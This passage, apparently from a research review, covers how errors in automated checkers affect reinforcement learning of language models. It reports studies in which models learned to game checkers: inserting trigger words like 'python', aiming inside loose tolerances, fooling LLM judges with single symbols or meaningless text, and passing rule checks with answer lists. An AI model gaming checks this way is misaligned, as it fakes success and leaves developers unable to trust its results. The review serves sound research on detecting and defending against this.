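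### How random errors shrink the signal

Suppose the checker's errors are random, so they depend only on whether a response is right. A right response then earns an average reward of 1 minus the false negative rate, and a wrong one earns an average reward equal to the false positive rate. The difference is

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

With a perfect checker the difference is 1, so random errors shrink the learning signal by this factor. Subtracting the group's mean reward doesn't change this. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that random errors multiply the average update by exactly J in Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

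Ordinary GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, which the errors also change. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that in large groups the expected difference between the advantages of right and wrong responses is

J / √(a(1 − a))

where a is the share of responses that the checker accepts.

Gupta and Joshi report two checkers' error rates on MATH-500, which Cai, Wang and Liu (2025) measured in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*. The last two columns show the formula's result, compared with a perfect checker's, for questions that the policy gets right 50% or 10% of the time.

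| Checker | False positives | False negatives | J | Signal kept, 50% right | Signal kept, 10% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 90% | 94% |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 51% | 31% |

On the harder questions, more than three quarters of the responses that the language model accepts are wrong, so GRPO loses much more of the signal than you would estimate from J alone. These figures assume random errors, but real checkers' errors usually aren't random.

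### Slower learning or a worse result?

Rad and colleagues model the policy as choosing among a few ways of answering a question. In the simplest case there is one right way and one wrong way, and the probability w of the wrong one changes over training time t as

dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Both are positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative. If J is zero, the policy only drifts by chance. The formula also implies that if the policy never gets a question right (w = 1), training won't change that, however good the checker is.

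Any positive J therefore leads to the same final accuracy, but a smaller J slows training. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly twice as long when J is 0.5.

To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, using unit tests as the perfect checker and adding random errors to its verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 validation problems on its first attempt. The table gives its accuracy after training, averaged over five runs.

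| False positives | False negatives | J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed at about J = 0, as predicted, and a J of only −0.1 destroyed almost all of the model's ability. But training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the runs with errors were still behind, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught up.

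*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes training two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with random errors and different numbers of responses per question, to test whether more computation closes the accuracy gap. The gap persisted even with much more. This counts against "rate, not fate" in practice, although sampling more responses isn't the same as training for longer.

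The prediction also changes if training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, as it often does. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, however long training lasts, accuracy then settles at a lower level with a checker that makes random errors than with a perfect one. The size of the gap depends on the penalty's weight. If the starting model gets a question right 20% of the time and the checker's false positive and false negative rates are both 25%, their formula gives a final accuracy of 41% with a penalty weight of 1, compared with 68% for a perfect checker. With a weight of 0.04, both accuracies exceed 99%.

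### Why false positives can cost more at the same J

In Rad and colleagues' experiment, accuracy was 1.4 points lower with false positives than with false negatives when J was 0.3 in both cases. That difference is only about eight of the 594 problems, but *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model's average score on six benchmarks was 48.4% with a perfect checker, 47.8% with 10% false negatives and 46.8% with 10% false positives.

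Rad and colleagues connect their result to another of their predictions, that late in training the share of wrong answers falls in proportion to 1/t² if there are no false negatives, and only 1/t if there are some. But this prediction supports the opposite conclusion, because it makes false negatives the more harmful error.

The share of responses the checker accepts is a better explanation. When the policy gets 12.8% of its responses right, a checker with 70% false negatives accepts about 4% of all responses, and one with 70% false positives accepts about 74%. In large groups, right responses score 1.56 more than wrong ones with the false negatives, but only 0.68 more with the false positives. In groups of eight, as in this experiment, the differences are about 0.75 and 0.60. The first drops so much because the checker with false negatives often accepts no responses in a group, and the policy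 learns nothing from that group.

False positives and false negatives harm training equally when the model's accuracy is 50%. Above that, false negatives do more harm. False positives are therefore worse mainly on hard questions, which developers often select for training.

### When models tolerate random errors

Gupta and Joshi review experiments by Lv and colleagues (2025), who reversed the rewards for a random share of questions, so that wrong responses earned 1 and right ones 0. With rewards reversed for 40% of questions, J is only 0.2, but Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500. It reached 75.85% with no rewards reversed. At 50%, J is zero, and the model didn't learn.

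Errors harm some other models more. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues trained two models with 30% false positives and 40% false negatives. Compared with error-free training, Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.2 points lower on MATH and Qwen3-4B scored 27.4 points lower, so the loss can vary widely at the same J. Some of the larger losses may come from the training setup. Gupta and Joshi note that El Mansouri and colleagues trained without GRPO's usual limit on the size of each update, and that restoring it in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about six points.

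Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied how the distribution of errors among responses affects training. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward. Reversing the results for a random 10% of whole groups of responses lowered the best validation score from 90.0% to 89.1%. Reversing them for the same share of responses, chosen individually at random, lowered it to 86.4%.

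Reversing every grade in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. In the group of eight, each right response gets −1.73 one time in ten and +1.73 the other nine times, for an average of +1.39. The average update keeps its direction but shrinks by a fifth.

Groups in which every response is wrong probably explain part of the difference. If the rewards for the whole group are reversed, every response still gets the same reward, so all the advantages are still zero. If the checker instead errs on each response separately, 57% of such groups will contain at least one error, and a wrong response that is the only one accepted gets a large advantage.

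Plesner and colleagues' results are less certain than their title suggests. With 20% of groups reversed, the average score late in training was within one point of the error-free score, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, and there were only 90 validation problems. With 40% of groups reversed, performance dropped substantially.

They also drew new errors each time a question came up. A question with reversed rewards in one pass through the data usually had correct rewards in the next, so the errors could average out.

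### When the answer key repeats the model's mistakes

A wrong reference answer produces the same error every time. Suppose the right answer is 12, but the key lists 10, which is also the model's most common mistake. If two responses give 12, four give 10 and two give something else, the four that match the key get an advantage of +1 and the others, including the two right ones, get −1, so more training makes the mistake more common. On this question the false negative rate is 100% and the false positive rate is 67%, so J is −0.67.

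If the key were 731, probably none of the responses would match it, so all the rewards would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a wrong label affects training only if the policy can produce a response that matches it.

Zhu and Kang studied the harmful kind of label. They started with a set of supposedly wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to training problems. Earlier researchers had trained on the full set and found that the model still improved a great deal, but 16.4% of the answers were actually right. Zhu and Kang removed those and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems, using its wrong answers as the reference answers.

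The model scored lower than after training on correct answers, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME problems and 8.5 on problems from the AMC, another American competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. Given several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than before training.

The table compares these losses with those from random errors.

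| Study | Errors | Share affected | Loss compared with error-free training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Rewards reversed at random | 40% of questions | 3.8 points on MATH-500 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Rewards reversed at random | 30% of groups | 2.0 points on Python problems |
| Zhu and Kang | Model's mistakes in the key | 10% of questions | 1.5 points on average over mathematics tests |
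| Zhu and Kang | Model's mistakes in the key | 50% of questions | Over 3 points on MATH-500 |
| Zhu and Kang | Model's mistakes in the key | 100% of questions | 9.0 points on MATH-500 |

The papers' losses differ less than their conclusions, which are that an imperfect checker is "good enough" and that noisy data is "destructive". But Qwen2.5-Math-7B had less to gain from training. On MATH-500, rewarding correct answers raised its score by at most nine points more than rewarding answers just for being boxed, so a loss of three points is at least a third of the gain from rewarding correctness. Lv and colleagues' model lost only about 5% of its improvement, but it started at 4.82%, so much of that improvement may have come from learning to present an answer properly.

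Zhu and Kang argue that random reversals are unrealistic because most checkers in use follow fixed rules and repeat their errors. They also tested naturally occurring mistakes, using the 600 text-to-SQL examples, 62% of which they had corrected. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5 to 12% lower than training on the corrected ones.

When they used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as the reference answers, the model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points worse than before training. This result is harder to explain, because most such labels match no response and so should have no effect. It may be that GRPO strongly rewards rare matches. In their groups of 16 responses, a single lucky guess would get an advantage of +3.87.

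### Errors that real checkers make

Real false positives can also be harmless if the model doesn't learn to produce them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with Python problems whose unit tests accepted some faulty programs. The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20 points. The false positives didn't become more common over 800 training steps.

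Rule-based checkers for mathematics more often err by rejecting correct answers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 boxed answers that a widely used rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct. People reviewed 200 of these and confirmed all but one. The checker most often rejected correct answers because the response or the reference answer contained ordinary words.

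Xu and colleagues then trained two Qwen2.5 models on 5,000 hard questions, with eight responses to each. Early in training, the checker rejected every response to 50% of the questions. According to the language models, only 35% of the questions had no right response. For the other 15%, the model had produced a right answer, but GRPO gave it no credit. The gap between the two percentages narrowed later in training.

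The gap may be smaller with ordinary training questions. Xu and colleagues chose questions with low measured pass rates, which can include easy questions whose right answers the checker rejected.

Their remedy, TinyV, is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that reviews only answers that the rules have rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised average scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. The gain was up to 10% on a test whose answers are hard to check. TinyV can reduce false negatives but may add false positives, and its false positive rate is unknown.

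Models can also learn to avoid false negatives. If a checker accepts a correct answer in a box but rejects the same answer without one, GRPO makes the boxed version more likely. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a model began answering in Chinese because the checker was rejecting correct answers in English. A model can't adapt like this when the checker rejects every form of the answer that the model produces.

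### Correcting the updates

A developer who knows a checker's error rates can try to compensate for them. A backward correction replaces each reward r with

(r − false positive rate) / J

For the language-model checker with J = 0.50, an accepted response then receives a reward of 1.32 and a rejected one receives −0.67. On average, right responses receive 1 and wrong ones receive 0, as they would with a perfect checker.

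Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction because it subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the same advantages whether the rewards are 0 and 1 or −0.67 and 1.32. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore used the correction in Dr. GRPO and in a version of GRPO that divides by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be with a perfect checker.

They tested the correction with AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model whose estimated false positive rate was 2.0% and false negative rate 39.2%. With the correction, Dr. GRPO raised Llama-3.2-1B's score on GSM8K from 52.5% to 59.2%, their largest gain with a real reward model. They estimated the error rates by changing numbers in correct answers to make wrong ones. Real mistakes may be harder to detect, so the actual false positive rate could be higher.

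The gain may not require knowing the error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues used the same rates for every question, so in Dr. GRPO the corrected advantages are the original advantages divided by J. This makes the reward count for more relative to the penalty for drifting, but it doesn't change which responses the model learns from. A developer could get the same effect by adjusting the training settings. This could also be why Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with the correction in one test with added errors, above the 65.7% it reached with perfect rewards.

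The GRPO results are also less clear than they look. The plain backward correction should make no difference under GRPO, but in one comparison accuracy was 3.7 points lower with it. Chance or some other detail of the setup must have caused that drop. The full correction's gains in the two tests with real reward models were smaller than that drop, at 2.7 and 2.8 points.

Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction, which needs only the false negative rate, n. During training, a small language model can estimate n by rechecking about 10% of the responses that the rules reject. The correction gives accepted responses a weight of n and rejected ones a weight of −(1 − n). These weights average zero for right responses and −J for wrong ones, where J is 1 minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. Training therefore makes wrong responses less likely at any false positive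 rate that keeps J positive.

According to Gupta and Joshi, this correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the false negatives depended on the format of the answer. With real checkers, the corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points. Correcting for errors may also protect a model's other abilities. When Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B without a correction, its score on ARC-C, a set of science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

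The corrections fail when the errors depend on the question. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true error rates for their wrong labels, and it still didn't help. In the example where the key lists 10, J is −0.67 on that question and close to 1 on questions with correct keys. A correction based on the average across questions can't reverse the updates for only the questions with wrong keys. Zhu and Kang also tried several other changes to GRPO on data with 50% wrong labels, and none did noticeably better than unmodified GRPO.

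A very small J is a problem even if the errors are random. With 40% false positives and 50% false negatives, J is 0.1 and the corrected rewards are 6 and −4, so each mistake has a large effect. At these error rates, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's GSM8K score from 48.4% to 56.3%, still far below the 74.3% the model reached with error-free rewards.

### When random rewards raise scores

A reward that ignores the response has a J of zero, so it shouldn't teach a model anything. But Gupta and Joshi review a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

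The paper that reported this effect attributes it to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update can change a token's probability. If the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times the old probability, a token with a probability of 0.9 can fall to its lower limit of 0.72 but can't reach its upper limit of 1.08, because no probability exceeds 1. The limits therefore restrict decreases more than increases for likely tokens, so random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in a style that resembles code, which may help it on these problems.

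Other researchers think MATH-500 was already in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could fill in the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that it couldn't have memorised, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Random rewards may therefore have made it better at recalling answers.

A third group argues that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains and that the strength of the model matters more. The group found that random rewards also improved some models outside the Qwen family, which memorisation by Qwen models can't explain. The studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, so the dispute remains open.

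All three explanations make experiments on checker errors harder to interpret. A model that improves by 20 points with a bad checker might have improved almost as much with no useful checker. Researchers can test for this with one run that gives random rewards and another that rewards only the answer's format. Rad and colleagues' run with J = 0 serves this purpose. Their model gained just 0.6 points in that run, so its larger gains at higher J probably came from the checker's verdicts.

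Zhu and Kang used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model at the centre of the dispute, but included a format-only run and tested on competition problems published after the model's release. Lv and colleagues' main result is for a related Qwen model on MATH-500, where the score can rise for reasons unrelated to the checker. The problem could affect much of the field, since 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model.

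## What happens when the model can exploit an error?

If a model can learn to trigger a checker's false positives, its accuracy can stall far below what it would otherwise reach, or training can destroy an ability the model already had. The checker's error rate before training does not reliably predict which of these will happen.

### A checker with planted faults

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They deliberately added faults to the checker but kept the exact version, so they could also track the oracle reward, the reward a perfect checker would have given.

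They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using 64 new questions per step and four responses to each. The table gives the trained models' accuracy on 500 other sums.

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No fault | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
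| Rejects right answers that use a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues call the outcomes delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors and the LaTeX fault only delayed training, although OLMo3-7B was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps with 50% random false negatives. Accuracy rose and then plateaued with "Certainly" or the 10% tolerance, and it collapsed with "python".

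Learning to use the trigger word could also change the rest of a model's answer. With "Certainly", Qwen opened with that word and then worked through the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote a short Python program, but it had no interpreter, so it made up the output. It gave about −33.05 for the sum above, which equals 79.637. The checker accepted the answer anyway, so training made this behaviour more common.

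Even the gains before the plateau may be partly superficial. The untrained Qwen model got 53.3% of the sums right when it sampled its words less randomly, not far below the 64.3% it reached with the "Certainly" fault.

The same patterns appeared in three repeated runs and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a similar experiment outside arithmetic, with rules written as code as the exact checker. In every repeated run, a 4-billion-parameter model trained against an overly lenient checker had a lower true reward than one trained on the exact reward.

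Faults can also interact. Qwen got past a checker that rejected English by answering in Chinese, while OLMo did so by adding repetitive text that fooled the language detector. Egashira and colleagues then combined this fault with the "Certainly" fault, giving priority to the rejection of English. This only delayed Qwen's training, because a model writing in Chinese rarely writes "Certainly". OLMo collapsed completely, which neither fault had caused alone.

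### Why "python" is worse than "Certainly"

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = the average of A*(y) over all responses y that contain t

Here A* is the GRPO advantage that the response would get from a perfect checker. In the earlier group of eight, right responses get +1.73 and wrong ones get −0.58. The trigger's conditional advantage in that group is about +0.58 if it appears in one right and one wrong response, and −0.58 if it appears only in wrong ones.

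If the value is positive, responses with the trigger tend to be better than average. Rewarding them also rewards some sound working, so the likely result is a plateau. If the value is negative, the checker is rewarding a habit associated with wrong answers.

The trigger's frequency before training matters too. Egashira and colleagues tested 51 three-word phrases as triggers, each in its own training run. All the phrases appeared in 5 to 15% of the untrained model's responses. They give four examples:

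| Phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The phrases "Let me verify" and "reason step by" have nearly the same conditional advantage, but "Let me verify" did almost no harm, while "reason step by" destroyed the model's accuracy. "Reason step by" appears in the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering.

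A trigger phrase's frequency probably matters because the model can earn rewards either by using the phrase or by answering correctly. If responses are independent, a phrase that occurs in 5.9% of responses appears at least once in about 22% of groups of four, and one that occurs in 12.8% appears in about 42%. The model therefore has fewer chances to be rewarded for using the rarer phrase before it learns to earn the reward by answering correctly.

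The starting error rate can't predict these results. Most responses were wrong at first, so a phrase's frequency is roughly the checker's starting false positive rate. That rate was about 12% for both "to the result" and "reason step by", but the final reward was 0.68 for the first and 0.02 for the second. If these errors had been random, J would have been about 0.88 in both cases and training would have been only slightly slower.

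A trigger that the model never produces does no harm. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the fault did not affect it. An unreliable trigger may also do less harm. When the checker accepted "python" responses only half the time, training was close to normal. A wrong response containing "python" then received an average reward of 0.5, so once the model got more than half its sums right, ordinary working earned a higher reward. When the checker accepted 80% of "python" responses, training slowed a great deal but no longer collapsed completely.

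A simple formula shows how training can lower accuracy while raising the checker's reward. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer. Its average reward R is then A + E, where A is the model's accuracy and E is the share of responses that are wrong but accepted. If training moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises R fastest, accuracy changes at the rate

dA/dt = |∇A|² + ∇A · ∇E

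The gradients ∇A and ∇E show which changes to the parameters would raise A and E. The first term is never negative. The second is negative if the changes that produce more accepted errors also make right answers less common, and accuracy falls if this term outweighs the first. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies in more detail when this happens and proposes a correction based on auditing some responses.

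### Accepting near misses

A loose numerical tolerance is a more realistic fault than a magic word. With a tolerance of 10%, the checker accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6 when the right answer is 79.637. By about step 50, the model had learned to give answers within the tolerance almost every time. Nearly all its responses then got the same reward, which left it little to learn from. A tolerance of 100% gave slightly worse results than 10%.

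Egashira and colleagues then cut the range in half, so that the checker accepted near misses only above the right answer or only below it. The checker now accepted fewer wrong answers, but the outcome was worse, especially for OLMo, whose training collapsed. They suggest that a one-sided range pushes the model to overestimate or underestimate. If the right answer is 79.637 and the checker accepts anything from there to 87.6, a model that is unsure of its arithmetic does best to aim for the middle of the range, around 83.6, whereas the middle of a symmetric range is the right answer.

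These tolerances are much looser than those in most mathematics checkers, but a tight tolerance can also cause trouble. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could already get close to the right answer before training. Its training collapsed at most of the tolerances and still reached a plateau at 10⁻⁴, a relative tolerance that accepts 10,001 for 10,000. This tolerance also accepts 79.630 for 79.637, so a model can get the last digits wrong and still pass.

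### How often does training need a perfect checker?

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty checker with the exact one at regular intervals. When they used the exact checker once every 10 steps, training that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed. With "python", training still collapsed, though slightly more slowly, and preventing the collapse required using the exact checker every second step.

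In most cases the model kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct working. The faulty checker then accepted every response and so gave no training signal, which meant the model learned almost entirely from the steps with the exact checker. When the exact checker was used on one step in ten, that was only 50 of the 500 steps.

This is encouraging if a developer has an accurate checker that is too slow or expensive to use all the time. It helps less if no such checker exists. The developer would also need to know in advance whether one step in ten is enough.

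### When a more accurate judge gives worse training

Natural faults can have the same effect as planted ones. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using Math-Verify and a second language model, which reviewed the answers Math-Verify had rejected and could accept them. They tried three models as the reviewer. The first was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a general model, and the second was the same model fine-tuned on about 20,000 examples of correct judgements. The third was general-verifier, which other researchers had trained to compare answers.

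The table gives the average score on six mathematics benchmarks after training on DeepScaleR or Skywork-OR1. The last column gives the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, after training on general science questions.

| Checker | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| With the general model | 57.3 | not tested | not tested |
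| With general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| With the fine-tuned judge | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The general model added 2.3 points on DeepScaleR and made training take 25.7% longer. More training with Math-Verify alone didn't match that gain, so the extra time was probably worth it.

The model exploited the fine-tuned judge too, even though fine-tuning had raised the judge's precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62% on answers that Math-Verify had rejected. At about step 450 on DeepScaleR, the reward from this judge suddenly rose while the oracle reward, which here came from GPT-4o, began to fall. The same thing happened at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on the science questions. The judge accepted some answers consisting of a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text, and the model had learned to produce them.

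The scores understate the damage because they come from each run's best checkpoint, before the worst of the collapse. On the science questions, even that checkpoint scored slightly below the untrained model.

A test on ordinary responses can easily miss such a weakness. If a model produces a certain kind of nonsense answer once in 10,000 responses, a test set of 2,000 responses has only an 18% chance of containing one. But Huang and colleagues generated 8,192 responses per training step, or about 3.7 million in 450 steps. That many responses would include hundreds of these answers, even if training never made them more common. If the judge accepts one of them and rejects every other response in its group, GRPO strongly reinforces that answer.

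Letting Math-Verify go first gives no protection against this, because the judge can still accept what Math-Verify has rejected.

The general judge has weaknesses too. Huang and colleagues tested both judges on 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answer. Answers made of empty symbols fooled the general judge 23.6% of the time and the fine-tuned judge 29.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model in training wasn't strong enough to exploit the general judge. It may also have failed to do so by chance, since it has to produce an answer that exploits a weakness before training can reinforce it. Only the fine-tuned judge's prompt included the question, so fine-tuning may not fully explain the difference between the judges.

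One successful training run is not enough reason to trust a checker. The general-verifier checker worked well here, but *Reasoning over mathematical objects* reports that training a smaller model with it on matrices, sets and equations made the model worse.

### Judges that give only a label

xVerify, which writes no reasoning before its verdict, was much harder to fool. The main types of meaningless or manipulative answer fooled its 3-billion-parameter version at most 1.1% of the time. Huang and colleagues then used it as the second checker in training. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward throughout, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose to 21.7% by the end, with no collapse.

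The researchers offer two reasons why a judge that gives only a verdict may be harder to fool. A misleading answer can distort the reasoning that a judge writes out before its verdict, which can't happen if the judge writes none. Training a model only to separate right answers from wrong ones may also teach it to ignore irrelevant features, such as a confident tone.

The comparison doesn't isolate either reason, because xVerify had different training data and was more accurate than the fine-tuned judge to begin with. Size is less likely to explain the difference, since a half-billion-parameter version of xVerify was just as robust in the static tests.

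Other evidence suggests that a simple output format isn't enough. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a judge gave yes-or-no verdicts and 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed. Most of the wrong answers the judge accepted were empty. xVerify's particular training may therefore matter more than the form of its verdict.

### A strict checker for the wrong property

A checker can be exploited even if it isn't a language model. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied logic puzzles in which a model has to find a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones. For example, if train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good rule is "a train goes east if it has a red car".

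The checker runs the proposed rule and correctly determines whether it gives every train the right label. But a list of the answers, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west", also gives every train the right label, so the checker accepts it even though it contains no rule.

Helff and colleagues closed this loophole by testing each rule on a copy of the puzzle with the trains and cars renamed. The rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list that mentions train 0 doesn't. The test also catches lists disguised as rules, such as "a train goes east if it has car 0, or car 10", which a ban on plain lists would miss.

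They then trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO for about 500 steps that differed only in the checker. With the original checker, the reward and the score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. After that, the reward kept rising while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points out of 10 by the end. In the copy rewarded for its score on renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero.

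This is strong evidence that the checker caused the behaviour, at least in a model of this size. Helff and colleagues also tested finished models for it on 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 used such a shortcut on 4 puzzles and GPT-5 nano on 368, including 184 of the 250 hardest. Models they believed were trained without RLVR never used one.

The comparison of finished models is less convincing than the controlled experiment. Helff and colleagues had to guess how the closed models were trained, and OLMo-3 32B used no shortcuts despite its RLVR training. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of that training, used 13. GPT-5 mini used no shortcuts at its lowest reasoning setting and more than 80 at its highest, but the share of the hardest puzzles it solved properly also rose, from 8% to 44%.

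Models with access to the grading program have sometimes altered it. In the train puzzles, the checker stayed intact, and the model only had to find an answer that the checker's designers hadn't considered.

### When a search exploits a numerical check

An exploitable checker can also mislead a search that doesn't train a model. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts a 1997 experiment in which a program evolved ways to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. It soon achieved almost perfect scores by making the simulated force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero.

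AlphaEvolve, a Google system, uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score best. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems and reports that it sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring instead of finding a real solution.

One problem asks how large this ratio can be for a function f:

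(the minimum over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx) / (∫ |f(x)| dx)²

Mathematicians had already proved that the answer lies between 0.37 and 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scoring program estimated the integrals numerically. In every attempt, AlphaEvolve eventually found a highly irregular function that exploited errors in the estimates and got an impossibly high score.

A simpler function shows how this can happen. Suppose a program estimates the average of cos²(100πx) between 0 and 1 from its values at x = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function equals 1 at every one of those points, so the program's estimate is 1. The true average is 1/2.

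Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width. A program can calculate the integral of such a function exactly, as a finite sum. This restricts the answers instead of improving the checker, but the same restriction led to better bounds on several related problems.

Conditions that must hold everywhere cause similar trouble if a program tests them only at certain points. For example, (x − 0.55)² − 0.001 is positive at every multiple of 0.1 but negative at 0.55. Georgiev and colleagues tightened their checks in different ways, depending on the problem:

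- For a problem about where a function last changes sign, they used a fast checker with floating-point numbers and a slower, more reliable one with exact fractions.
- For bounds on how densely spheres can fill space, they needed exact fractions and extra digits.
- For polynomials on a circle, they tested a limited number of points during the search and more points afterwards.
- For 593 spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions, they made the overlaps extremely small and then used a theorem to show that an exact arrangement exists.

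The sphere arrangement has the strongest guarantee because the theorem justifies the tolerance. Testing more points on a circle makes an error less likely, but the largest value could still lie between two tested points.

Other users of AlphaEvolve have had similar problems. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) mentions apparently perfect scores that came from weak tests or a faulty scoring system. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that if breaking a rule only deducts points, the search may find solutions that score higher overall by breaking it, and recommends a much larger penalty.

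A false success is easier to discard in a search than in training. A mathematician can examine the final function or arrangement from a search and reject it, but a model that has learned in training to exploit its checker may keep doing so on new questions.

### Have judges that run code faced this pressure?

CoSineVerifier and a much less accurate judge that runs tools have both improved training, but there is little evidence on whether models learn to exploit such judges.

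Better benchmark scores don't rule out exploitation. Training with the judge that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned gave a slightly better best score than training with Math-Verify on DeepScaleR, but the same run later collapsed. Only the comparison with an oracle reward showed that the model had exploited the judge.

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false positives during training, and none took the reward from a judge that runs tools. They also say that no training studies of "agentic verification" exist yet, but the audits they cite there concern a different problem, programs that grade the work of AI agents.

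A judge that runs code may be more robust than one that only writes text. A program that tries to subtract a meaningless answer from the reference will probably crash, and the judge can then reject the answer. But the judge also writes text before and after running the program, so a misleading answer might still affect what it tests or how it interprets the output.

Incomplete tests may be a bigger danger. If a judge checks equations only by substitution, as in the x³ = x example, a model could learn to give one easy solution to every such question and never look for the rest. Unlike nonsense, these answers contain a lot of correct mathematics, so the model might stop improving in a way that is hard to notice.

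To find out, researchers could train a model on questions that have an exact checker, but use a tool-executing judge as the reward and keep the checker's results out of training. A second run with the same judge but no interpreter would show whether running code helps. Both runs would need to continue well beyond 450 steps, when the problem appeared on DeepScaleR, and be repeated several times, since a model may exploit a weakness in one run but not in another. Saving the judge's programs would show which tests the wrong answers had passed.

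## Can executed checks replace the answer key in training?

In small experiments, models trained without an answer key, but with a program or a proof checking some of their answers, have done almost as well as models trained with a key. The checks correct some mistakes in the majority vote among the model's own answers, but leave many others uncorrected.

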